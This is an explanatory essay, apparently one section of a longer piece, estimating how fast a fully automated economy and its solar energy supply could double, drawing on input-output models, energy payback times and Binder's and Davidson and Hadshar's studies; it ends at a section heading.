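Some measures of AI progress could become infinite without much consequence. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. This time becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%, but the system has only become perfect at one set of tasks. METR's time horizon has a similar property, so its rapid growth is not in itself evidence of an approaching economic singularity.

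The laboratories' reports are therefore mainly evidence about the software loop, where a round takes about three months. The wider economy also needs robots, power stations and chip factories to grow, and construction delays could keep its generation time at several years even if new AI models arrive every few weeks.

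## How fast machines can make more machines

If machines could do all the work, on building sites and in factories as well as in offices, a shortage of people would no longer limit growth. The limit would be how quickly the stock of machines, factories and robots could double by building more of itself. Economists have known how to calculate this doubling time since the 1940s. With present production methods, it is about a year.

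### An industry that builds its own machines

Imagine an economy that makes only one product, machines, and uses them to make more machines. If it reinvests everything, three numbers determine how fast it grows:

growth rate = (1 − a)/b − δ

- a is the share of output that production uses up as materials and parts.
- b is the capital needed per unit of yearly output, so b = 1 means that $100 of machines produce $100 of output a year.
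- δ is the share of the machines that wears out each year.

If a is 0.3, b is 1 and δ is 0.08 (all invented values), $30 of every $100 of output goes on materials and $8 on replacing worn-out machines, which leaves $62 for expansion. The economy then grows at a rate of 0.62 a year and doubles in about 13 months.

Saving materials or making machines last longer speeds growth only a little. Even if no materials were used up and machines never wore out, the growth rate would rise only to 1 per year, a doubling every eight months. Halving b would do more, raising the rate to 1.32 and cutting the doubling time to about six months.

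Real economies grow far more slowly because they reinvest little of their output. According to Binder, people consume about four-fifths of it, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Building many more factories today would be pointless because nobody would be free to staff them.

### Four hundred industries

A real economy needs steel to make machines and machines to make steel. In the 1930s, the economist Wassily Leontief began to record such links in input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for war. The US government still surveys businesses for the tables every five years, and the latest detailed set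 covers 2017.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. A made-up economy with two industries, where nothing wears out, shows the principle. For each $1 of yearly output, machine works need $0.50 of machines and use up $0.20 of steel, while steel mills need $4 of machines.

If making steel required no machines, the stock of machines would grow at a rate of 1/0.5, or 2 a year, and double every four months. But each $1 of annual machine output uses $0.20 of steel, which takes another $0.80 of machines in the mills to produce. The total needed is therefore $1.30 of machines, so growth falls to 1/1.3, or 0.77 a year, and the doubling time rises to 11 months. Steel mills hold more than 60% of the machines, although steel sales are only a fifth of machine sales.

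With hundreds of industries, the calculation finds the mix that lets them all grow at the same rate, where each produces just enough to supply the others' materials, repairs and new capacity. The highest such rate is the Von Neumann growth rate. An economy that starts with a different mix can still approach this rate by building up the industries it lacks.

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies this method to 398 US industries. It combines the input-output tables with official figures on each industry's equipment and buildings, how fast they wear out, and public infrastructure such as roads. In the model, robots and data centres replace all workers, while every industry keeps its 2017 methods. In the central case, the economy grows at 0.788 a year, doubling every 10.6 months.

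In the resulting economy, construction makes up 19.5% of output, up from 4.7% today, and machinery makes up 17.1%, up from 1.1%. Consumer goods disappear because they do not help to build factories. Less detailed tables for other rich countries give similar results. Without labour costs and at present running hours, the doubling time is 1.8 years in Germany, 1.4 in Japan and 1.0 in France.

### Robot costs and running hours

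The central case assumes a robot body costs $30,000. If it works 24 hours a day and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Its control software runs in a data centre, where a server with eight graphics processors (GPUs) costs $425,000, including the building and power supply. Binder assumes one server can replace 130 workers.

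The table gives doubling times for different costs and running hours, before any delays.

| Running hours | Labour free | Central costs | Robots and computing ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 14 months | 15 months | 25 months |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 10 months | 11 months | 18 months |
| Every hour of the year, no stops | 6 months | 7 months | 12 months |

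Running hours matter because a factory that works three shifts produces more from the same equipment. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows because robots can change tools faster than people but machines still have to cool. If equipment wore out in proportion to use instead of age, growth would be 2.5 to 9 percentage points a year lower in those two rows.

In the August article, Binder writes that a tenfold increase in robot and chip costs would not change the growth rate significantly. The table doesn't quite support this, because that increase in costs adds about seven months to the doubling time when factories run around the clock. The computing cost is also very uncertain, because Binder bases it on an estimate of the computation needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. A rough extrapolation from the table suggests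 that the economy would take three years or more to double if replacing each worker took 100 times as much computing power.

### Why delays cost more when growth is fast

We have assumed so far that every new machine starts work as soon as it leaves the factory, but steel and concrete may sit in a half-finished building for a year. In an economy growing by 3% a year, the owner loses little by waiting. At a continuous growth rate of 0.8 a year, however, the economy becomes five times as large during a two-year project, and the materials tied up in the project contribute nothing to that growth.

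The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains the effect with a one-industry model. Let c be the growth rate without delays, and let output become useful capital only after a delay of τ years. At a steady growth rate g, the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ) when it produced the capital that comes into use today. Growth therefore has to satisfy

g = c·e^(−gτ)

Faster growth makes the last factor smaller, which holds growth back. With a delay of six months, the equation gives these values:

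| Growth rate without delay | Doubling time without delay | Growth rate with delay | Doubling time with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 0.41 | 20 months |
| 1 | 8 months | 0.70 | 12 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 1.13 | 7 months |
| 4 | 2 months | 1.71 | 5 months |

The delay reduces the growth rate by less than a fifth in the first row and by more than half in the last. When growth is slow, the best way to speed it up is to get more output from each machine, but shortening the delay helps more when growth is fast. As with AI research, though, a delay alone sets no strict minimum for the doubling time.

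Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robots working day and night could finish one in three to six months. On average, materials wait only about half the construction time, because the last ones arrive just before the building opens. If equipment waits about five weeks, increasing the average wait for buildings from three months to two years lengthens the doubling time from 12 months to 17.

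Binder's combined estimate assumes waits of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, and higher costs for mining and energy as the best deposits run out. The economy then grows at a rate of 0.59 a year if factories run around the clock, doubling in 14 months, and 0.95 a year if they never stop, doubling in nine months.

### Getting there from today's economy

An automated economy would not grow this fast at first, because today's industries produce too many consumer goods and too few machines. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the quickest transition from the present US economy to the fast-growing one. In this calculation, an imaginary planner decides at every moment how much each of 71 industries produces and invests, while consumption stays at its present level.

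Machinery and metals double within months, but the output of power stations and other utilities grows much more slowly. Binder uses utility output to measure the size of the whole economy, since all production needs energy.

| Energy output | Running hours as today | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | after 4.3 years | after 2.4 years |
| Reaches four times today's level | after 6.2 years | after 3.8 years |
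| Reaches eight times today's level | after 7.7 years | after 4.9 years |

The first doubling takes longest because the economy is still changing its mix of industries. The third takes 13 months if factories run around the clock, and by then growth is close to its maximum. The number of robots grows in a similar way, from almost none to about 20 million after four years and hundreds of millions after eight.

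These figures leave out delays. If new capital takes half a year to come into use and the economy reinvests half its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. With a one-year delay and 30% of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Reinvesting more than about 70% makes no difference, because the machinery and construction industries cannot expand any faster. Converting existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most, since most of them are homes or are still serving people.

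The transition could also start small. In a simpler version of the model, investors put 13% of US output into a separate robot economy, which reinvests everything it makes, and total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, total output doubles in about 12 years, because a sector that doubles roughly every year needs seven more years to make up for starting 130 times smaller.

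Binder's planner makes no mistakes and starts with robots that can already do every job. Real investors would need time to respond, and the first robot factories would probably take longer to build than later ones. But much of the shift towards machinery and automation may happen before machines can do all the work. The estimate of four to five years is therefore a reasonable guide to what industry could physically do after full automation, though it could be too long or too short.

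### Factories without people

So far, robots have simply taken over jobs in factories designed for human workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how much faster the economy could grow without new technology if production methods were chosen for speed.

Companies could stop building offices, canteens and vehicle cabs, and stop paying for services such as payroll. They could also run every plant more like the best ones. A plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more output from its inputs than the average plant, and Binder assumes that AI management could close about a third of that gap.

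Equipment would not have to last as long, either. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine built to last that long would be a negligible part of the capital stock for almost all of its life. Cheaper machines that wear out sooner would allow faster growth.

Finally, industry could return to methods that use more labour and less machinery. Robots and computing would cost about 8% of a present-day wage, so a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment could be better than a modern one with five workers and much more machinery. Binder lets the economy choose among methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for the 97 industries whose products are similar enough to compare.

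| Production methods | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, fastest building times demonstrated so far | 0.68 | 12 months |
| The same, without buildings and services for human staff | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better management, short-lived equipment and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | about 6 months |
| Best method from any of the five years, all comparable goods, with better management and short-lived equipment but without buildings and services for human staff | 1.69–1.84 | about 5 months |

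Binder's central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The second row is the most reliable, since a factory without people clearly does not need offices. The upper estimates are weaker, partly because the limits on how cheaply each kind of equipment could be built are guesses by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements. The calculation also omits the rising cost of raw materials, so a doubling in about half a year is better evidence of what might be possible than of what to expect.

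### Estimates from factories and robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) starts earlier, when AI can plan and supervise work but robots cannot yet do it. Workers might wear phones with cameras so that AI could instruct each of them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double the average worker's output, and that better organisation could triple the average firm's. Office workers who lose their jobs could double the manual workforce. Together, the three changes would raise physical output about tenfold, or 3.3 doublings.

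This is a one-off gain, because there is a limit to how well people can work. It also looks too large for today's factories to achieve. Doubling the workforce doubles output only if there are machines for the new workers to use, and in Binder's model, running plants around the clock raises the growth rate by only about 40%. A tenfold increase would require many new machines or much better use of the old ones.

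In the second stage, robots replace the workers and begin to build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. The first uses US manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, it would take about two years to produce as much capital as it uses. The one-industry formula gives a slightly shorter time because new machines start contributing before the two years are over. If 8% of the capital wears out each year, the stock grows at a rate of 2.6/5.4 − 0.08 = 0.40 a year and doubles in 21 months. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and settle on a year or less.

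Their second method estimates how soon a robot could earn back its cost. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive might do $240,000 of work a year, so one that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But today's price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory, because that cost is normally spread over many years. If the number of robots is to double every few months, most of the factories have to be new, and each robot's price has to cover more of the factory's cost. Allowing for this, and for cheaper AI labour, brings the estimate back to about a year.

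Elsewhere in the same paper, Davidson and Hadshar are less definite and expect initial doublings to take "a few years". The world's stock of industrial robots most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar's agreement with Binder is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, which they give more weight.

### Whether chip factories can keep up

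Robots need chips, and the most advanced chips come from very complicated factories. In East Asia, new chip plants reach volume production 28 to 32 months after construction starts, according to McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity*, and plants in the United States and Europe take longer. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, forecasts that capacity for advanced chips will grow by 14% a year from 2025 to 2028, which would double it in just over five years. Capacity for the newest generation is growing faster, from under 200,000 wafers a month to more than 500,000 over the same period, but that still means doubling only about every two and a quarter years.

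Companies that supply chip factories are also under strain. ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, and at the peak of the Covid boom it could meet only about half of demand, according to the Dutch trade publication Bits&Chips. ASML is now expanding, but its customers can also add capacity only so fast.

Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, conclude that a shortage of skilled people will hold back production over the next decade. Full automation would remove that shortage. The post *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* considers AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, and argues that this probably would not greatly speed up the building of advanced chip plants. But it assumes that people still do the physical work, so its argument applies more to the years before full automation than to the growth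 rate afterwards.

Responding to the chip objection, Binder, who posts online as djbinder, argued that chip production is only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even if chips are expensive. Binder added that the economy can make up for long delays by building more plants earlier.

Chips are cheap but essential, so their effect on growth depends on how much capital it takes to expand the supply. Suppose that chip plants normally make up 1% of all capital and that everything in them becomes useful only after 30 months. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, the economy grows 4.5-fold in that time, so chip plants, including unfinished ones, tie up about as much capital as if they made up 4.5% of the total. This slows growth by a few per cent, which supports Binder's reply for an economy that is already growing steadily.

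The reply is weaker for the first few years, when only a few companies can build the necessary equipment. Binder concedes that a chip shortage may not show up in the transition model because chipmaking is grouped into a larger industry, and has not studied the question in detail. The risk of a shortage depends heavily on how much computing power each robot needs. If each of the first 20 million robots does the work of four people, Binder's central assumption implies that running them all would take about five million GPUs. If the estimate of the brain's computing power is 100 times too low, it would take 500 million. Binder accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher than assumed could slow growth considerably, but expects those costs to fall quickly.

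### How much people choose to reinvest

The maximum growth rate assumes that nobody consumes any of the growing output. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half of its output doubles every 20 months, as does the flow of goods and services to people. That is about twice the doubling time in the central case without delays. With the delays and higher mining costs of the combined estimate, reinvesting half would give a doubling time of a little over two years.

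Economists often estimate how much people would choose to save with a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

growth rate = (Von Neumann growth rate − ρ)/θ

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer. Published estimates of θ range from about 1 to 2. If θ is 1.5 and people do not discount the future at all, a maximum rate of 0.59 becomes a growth rate of 0.39, and the economy doubles in 21 months. If people discount the future by 30% a year because they fear a catastrophe, the growth rate falls to 0.19, and the economy takes 3.6 years to double. In an illustration with the same maximum rate, Binder gets a doubling time of 2.2 years.

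Growth would also require demand for the output. Binder estimates that bringing everyone up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Even without new products, that is enough demand for more than three doublings. Governments could also order weapons, and companies could build factories in the hope of later profits. But consumers might not want a million times more cars and houses, so demand could stop growth well before any physical limit does.

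Governments might also forbid such growth. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview by Fin Moorhouse, Binder argues that output could double every year even under heavy regulation, and that competition would make restraint hard to sustain. If one US state banned the robots, companies would build in another. If the United States held back and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If two countries start at the same size, each with a maximum growth rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will be more than twice as large after two years.

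This argument shows that restraint would mean giving up a lot, but it doesn't show that restraint is impossible. It also assumes that a country could build an automated economy almost anywhere. If robots depend on chips from a few factories, that bottleneck would slow growth and also make restraint easier, because the governments that control the factories could enforce a limit on everyone else, at least for some years.

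Vasco Grilo objects that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. This is a fair objection, because input-output tables describe what factories could do if their owners reinvested as much as possible, not whether the owners will. But the tables do show that slow growth after full automation would have to come from people's choices or input shortages, because machines can multiply much faster.

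### Why there is no singularity without better methods

In the one-industry formula, growth depends on a, b and δ, none of which changes with the size of the economy. A thousand factories take as long to double in number as one does. If production methods stay the same, the scale exponent B is therefore zero, doubling times are constant and there is no singularity. Growth speeds up only while the economy moves from today's mix of industries to the fastest-growing mix.

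A singularity would require b, the capital needed per unit of yearly output, to keep falling towards zero. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become easier to make as production expands, because costs in many industries fall with experience. Costs halve after about three doublings of cumulative research in the economy as a whole, and after one to ten doublings of production in most industries. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles.

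If the growth rate doubles after n doublings of the stock, the scale exponent B is 1/n. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | B | Each doubling compared with the last | Time until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2 years |
| 3 | 0.33 | 79% | 4.8 years |
| 5 | 0.2 | 87% | 7.7 years |

Even modest learning would turn yearly doublings into a singularity within a decade if nothing else slowed growth. Davidson and Hadshar warn that buildings or other equipment might improve less quickly than robots and limit their growth.

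The historical trend is another reason for doubt. Binder calculated the Von Neumann growth rate from older US tables and found that it had fallen by more than half since 1947. Over those decades, manufacturers replaced workers with machinery, which made goods cheaper but increased the capital needed to produce them. Falling costs are therefore poor evidence that machines can copy themselves faster. If robots made labour cheap, engineers would have more reason to save capital instead, but there is little experience to show how much they could save.

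An engineer who commented on Binder's third part estimated that a workshop could copy itself in about five weeks if everything in it were a fifth of its normal size, because most industrial processes run faster at smaller scales. That would be a large gain, but it would happen only once. A singularity would require machines to keep shrinking, or improving in some other way, without end.

Delays would also have to shrink for a singularity to occur. In the equation with a fixed delay, g rises only with the logarithm of c once c is large. If learning makes c rise as a power of the economy's size, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of that size. Growth is then double-exponential, as in Ord's example from AI research. Any minimum time for building and installing a machine therefore rules out a singularity for the values of B in the table.

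## How fast an energy supply can reproduce itself

Machines that build more machines need more power, and solar panels, cables and power stations all take energy to build. An energy supply that has to power its own expansion can grow only as fast as it generates the energy needed to build more of it. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. Binder has designed a solar power system that might do this in ten days, which would let the energy supply double about every two weeks, even counting the energy needed to build the factories.

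### Payback time as a speed limit

The energy payback time of a power system is the time it needs to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. One MJ is about 0.28 kilowatt-hours. If all the energy from a field of such panels goes into making more panels, the field grows by a tenth of its size each day. In general,

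highest growth rate = 1 / energy payback time

shortest doubling time = 0.693 × energy payback time

An energy supply with a payback time of ten days can double every seven days, and one with a payback time of one year can double every 8.3 months.

A payback time sets a strict minimum for the doubling time, whereas a construction delay does not. If the payback time cannot fall below some positive value, the energy supply cannot become infinite in a finite time.

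The rule applies only to an energy source that has to power its own growth. *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance* (Louwen, van Sark and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 40 studies of silicon solar panels. The payback time in 1992 was about five years, which would have allowed growth of 20% a year, but solar capacity grew by an average of 45% a year between 1975 and 2015. Other power stations supplied the extra energy. For decades, making the world's solar panels had used more energy than the panels had produced, and they probably broke even around 2011. Coal and gas could also power the start of a much larger solar boom, but not once solar power had outgrown them.

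The payback time is now about one year, according to the *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute. It depends on sunshine. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) gives 0.44 years for a rooftop system in India and 1.42 years in Canada, or doubling times of about four and twelve months. Such estimates usually credit a panel with all the fuel a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, which can make the payback time look shorter than it would be in an economy that runs on solar power.

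Louwen and colleagues also found that the energy needed to make solar panels fell by 12% to 13% with each doubling of capacity. If this continued forever, growth would be hyperbolic with B of about 0.2, and solar power could reach infinity in about five years. This can't happen, because making the materials requires a minimum amount of energy.

### Why today's solar panels would slow an automated economy

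Binder used the 2017 input-output tables to calculate a payback time for each industry. This is the time the industry's capital would need to produce enough of its own product to replace itself, including what its suppliers use. The calculation assumes that robots do all the work and factories run around the clock.

| Industry | Payback time with today's energy sources | Payback time with solar electricity |
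|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

With solar power, electricity is by far the slowest industry to reproduce itself. Its payback time of 1.57 years limits its growth rate to 0.64 a year. The maximum growth rate for the whole economy falls from 1.15 a year, a doubling every seven months, to 0.48 a year, a doubling every 17 months. Both figures leave out construction delays. The economy's maximum is lower than the limit for any single industry because each industry has to supply the others as well as itself.

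At today's production costs, Binder writes, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would therefore take closer to two years than one to double. Burning fossil fuels would allow faster growth for a while, but cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and climate damage would limit the use of coal and gas.

Even if energy were free, the maximum growth rate of an economy with today's energy sources would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling every five and a half months. Growth would still be limited because machine tools, steel and other capital goods take time to reproduce themselves.

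### The least energy that materials need

Engineers can shorten the payback time by using less energy per kilogram of material or by using less material. Thermodynamics limits the first approach. Iron and aluminium ores, for example, contain metal bound to oxygen, and separating the two takes a minimum amount of energy, however good the process is. Chemists calculate this minimum from the Gibbs free energy.

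| Material | Energy used today (MJ per kg) | Thermodynamic minimum (MJ per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Silicon power switches | 66 | 8 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |

The real gap is smaller than the table suggests, because the middle column counts electricity as the fuel burned to generate it. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Copper's minimum is negative because its ore contains sulphur, and burning the sulphur releases more energy than freeing the metal requires. Producing copper still takes a lot of energy, because miners have to dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

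Using less material can save far more energy than switching materials. Most materials take similar amounts of energy per kilogram to produce, within a factor of ten, but one layer of a solar panel can be thousands of times thinner than another. Solar manufacturers have already cut their silicon use from about 16 grams per watt of capacity in 2004 to 2 grams in 2024, according to Fraunhofer ISE.

### A power system built for speed

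Binder's design takes this approach as far as known physics and decades of further engineering might allow. Fossil fuel and nuclear systems could in principle also generate the energy used to build them within days or weeks, but fossil fuels are finite and nuclear plants take a long time to build. Binder therefore chose solar power and designed every part to last one year instead of the usual 20 or more, since durability is mostly wasted when growth is this fast.

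The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, like the sheeting farmers lay over fields. Robots roll it out on the ground and fix it with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so well that each layer needs to be only half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

A square metre of this film weighs 100 grams including the staples, takes about 4 MJ to make and delivers an average of 40 watts at a sunny site. It generates the energy used to make it in 28 hours. The perovskite accounts for only two of those hours, because most of the energy goes into the plastic and aluminium oxide that protect it from damp and wear.

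A power supply also needs wiring and storage. In Binder's design, copper cables take the current to converters that raise the voltage, and bare aluminium lines on steel towers carry the power to where it is used. Iron-air batteries store energy for the night by turning iron ore into metallic iron, and release it as the iron rusts. They lose about 45% of the energy, compared with 10% to 15% for lithium-ion batteries, but need roughly a tenth as much material for the same storage.

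No battery is likely to take very little energy to build relative to what it can store. The strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a material can store and also determines how much energy making that material takes. Even the iron-air battery, which uses ore that needs almost no processing, takes 3.8 MJ to build for every MJ it can deliver from a full charge.

The payback time of the whole system depends mainly on how far the electricity has to travel:

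| Distance | No storage | With storage | With storage, materials at their thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days | 1.4 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days | 2.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 days | 28.4 days | 9.9 days |

With storage and a 1,000 km transmission line, the wiring and converters account for 6.6 days of the 10.4-day payback time, and the panels for less than two. Storage shortens the payback time over long distances because a line without it has to carry the midday peak, which takes about 2.5 times as much metal.

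Cutting the energy payback time of solar panels from a year to ten days would require a new design, because gradual improvement of today's panels would not be enough. If the energy needed to make a panel fell by 13% with each doubling of capacity, the cut would take about 26 doublings, and that many panels would need more sunlight than reaches the Earth.

### Adding the factories and the delays

So far, the payback time covers only the energy that goes directly into the power system, not the energy needed to build the smelters and factories that make its parts. That energy would matter much more in an economy that doubles every two weeks than it does today, because most of the smelters and factories would be only a few weeks old.

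An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes about 2.6 million MJ to build, as much energy as is needed to make the aluminium it produces in 16 days. If the economy grows at a rate of 20 per year, the average cell is 18 days old, so building the cells adds almost 90% to the energy needed to make the aluminium.

Adding up this effect for 36 processes gives

g × (T₀ + K·g) = 1

Here g is the growth rate, T₀ is the payback time if factories cost nothing, and K measures how much the factories add. For the 1,000 km system with storage, T₀ is 10.4 days and K is 154 days squared. The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or 20 a year, which means a doubling every 13 days. The largest contributions to K are these:

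| Process | Share of T₀ | Time for a plant to process as much energy as it took to build | Share of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelting | 29% | 16 days | 30% |
| Making transmission towers | 4% | 78 days | 19% |
| Making silicon power switches | 1% | 151 days | 11% |
| Copper smelting and refining | 4% | 21 days | 5% |
| Making battery catalysts | 0.5% | 150 days | 5% |

Delays add a few more days. Materials take time to smelt, shape and install, and a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. On average, builders spend energy on the system 2.4 days before the system starts to produce any. Binder assumes that robots can build most factories in two to three weeks. Aluminium smelters and porcelain kilns take up to five weeks, because their linings would crack if heated too quickly.

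| What the calculation includes (1,000 km, with storage) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Power system only, no delays | 35 | 7 days |
| Power system only, with delays | 29 | 9 days |
| Power system and factories, no delays | 20 | 13 days |
| Power system and factories, with delays | 16 | 16 days |

With factories and delays included, the doubling time is about nine days if the economy uses the electricity on the spot and 23 days if it sends the electricity 1,000 km, in both cases without storage. These figures assume that all the factories are next to each other. Even if materials spent twelve days in transit between each step and the next, the energy supply could double in about a month or less.

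On the hyperbolic path with B = 0.5, where the next doubling takes 20 years, the economy would reach the 17-month limit of today's solar technology after about eight doublings and the 16-day limit after about 18. By then it would be about 200,000 times its present size, and if energy use had grown in proportion, it would need more power than the Earth receives in sunlight.

### How far to trust the design

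Nobody has built this system. Manufacturers do not yet mass-produce perovskite panels of this type, and one of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests (a year has 8,760). A simpler catalyst would reduce the share of energy that the battery returns only slightly, from 55% to about 50%.

Even if the whole system lasted only two months, growth would also slow by only about a tenth, because most of the equipment in such a fast-growing system would be less than a month old. Once growth stopped, however, replacing everything every two months would use about a sixth of the energy produced.

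The factories are harder to check. Binder used the AI model Claude to help design the system, to work out the lightest plant for each process and to estimate how long each would take to build. Relative to what they process, the present-day equivalents of most of these plants take one to six times as much energy to build. Trucks are the main exception, at 19 times as much. Binder therefore repeated the calculation with as much capital as today's industries use. The doubling time without delays rose from 13 days to 32, so the result of "weeks" does not depend on the AI model's plant sizes.

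Building times are a larger risk. If every factory took a year to build instead of a few weeks, the same method would give a doubling time of about seven weeks. A single slow process could lengthen the doubling time further. If the plants that make silicon power switches took 30 months to start production, as advanced chip plants do, and everything else went to plan, the energy supply would take about two and a half months to double, even though the switches account for only 1% of the direct energy. This case is pessimistic because power switches are simpler than advanced chips, but it shows how much the design depends on fast construction in every part of the supply chain.

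Other industries may reproduce themselves more slowly than the energy supply. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to hold growth back much, but is less sure about robots, vehicles and computer chips, which have longer supply chains. The input-output tables give a ten-day payback time for computing, but this is weak evidence that chip production can grow quickly, because it leaves out the time needed to build a chip plant.

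Robot production currently doubles about every three years, according to *How fast could robot production scale up*, by the research group Epoch AI. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times present output, or five doublings. These figures describe human-run factories responding to today's demand, so they are a better guide to the start of an industrial boom than to its top speed.

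Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls this kind of work exploratory engineering, which means working out in detail how people could build a future technology. Binder's solar design is the only public example Epoch AI could think of that combines exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. Epoch AI wants more such studies that vary these assumptions to see how much the conclusions change.

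The method has had some successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide network of communication satellites about 19 years before one existed. Epoch AI admits that it picked these examples to make its point and that a list of failures might look much worse. It also notes that such studies can show a technology is feasible, but not when it will arrive. Binder's result is likewise a speed that physics seems to allow after a great deal of engineering.

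### Algae, flies and very small machines

Living things can copy themselves much faster. *Clean green machine up in lights*, from the University of Technology Sydney, describes a reactor in which some algae double every two hours. Thangaraj's *Duckweed Factsheet* gives a doubling time of less than 48 hours for duckweed, a small floating plant, in the best conditions.

The reactor's algae grow under electric light, so they do not depend on daylight. Duckweed is a better comparison because it collects its own energy in open ponds. Duckweed's doubling time is close to the 1.7-day payback time of Binder's system without storage or long-distance lines.

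Algae and duckweed can grow this fast partly because they use energy where they collect it. An industrial economy also needs electricity, large structures that keep their shape, and ways to move energy over long distances. Algae provide none of these, so even fast-growing algae could not power a steelworks.

Davidson and Hadshar look instead at animals with brains, which can respond to their surroundings in complicated ways. A pair of fruit flies could in theory become 202 flies in eight days, doubling in just over a day. Rats can double in about six weeks. Epoch AI considers the fruit-fly comparison weak evidence on its own, because it may not carry over to machines. It is even weaker evidence about energy, because flies and rats eat food in which plants have already stored the Sun's energy.

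Davidson and Hadshar expect the fastest machines to be very small. A cube half as wide has twice as much surface for its volume, so it can take in materials faster relative to its mass. The final stage of the industrial explosion they describe is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build a wide range of larger things. Besides copying themselves, these machines would need to build the machines that build everything else in a modern economy, either by following built-in rules or by taking instructions from an AI system. A fruit fly cannot take such instructions because nobody can program it.

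Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks. As a check, they extend the learning curves of existing industries until the Earth has as many robots as sunlight could power. Depending on the curve, the doubling time falls to a few days, a few hours or less than a second. The last is impossible with solar power, because even if producing its materials took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, Binder's panel would need about nine hours to generate the energy used to make it.

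Even with nanotechnology, the strength of chemical bonds would still limit batteries, and cables would lose energy as heat. Binder therefore expects that a nanotechnological economy would take weeks to double if it stored power overnight and sent it across a country. If tiny machines could do all their work where the sunlight falls, the main constraint would be the thickness of the solar panels, and the energy supply might double in several days.

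## How large an economy the Earth and Sun can support

An energy supply that keeps doubling eventually runs out of fuel, land or ways to get rid of its heat. If each unit of output keeps needing as much energy as it does today, the economy can double about six times before its waste heat matters for the world's climate. It can double 13 times before it uses as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight, and 44 times before it needs the Sun's whole output. Oil and several metals would run short earlier, but most of them have substitutes.

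*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) starts from world energy use of 633 exajoules (EJ, 10¹⁸ joules) a year, an average of about 20 terawatts (TW, trillion watts). Binder's figures for materials start from 18 TW, only a sixth of a doubling lower.

### Oil, gas and coal

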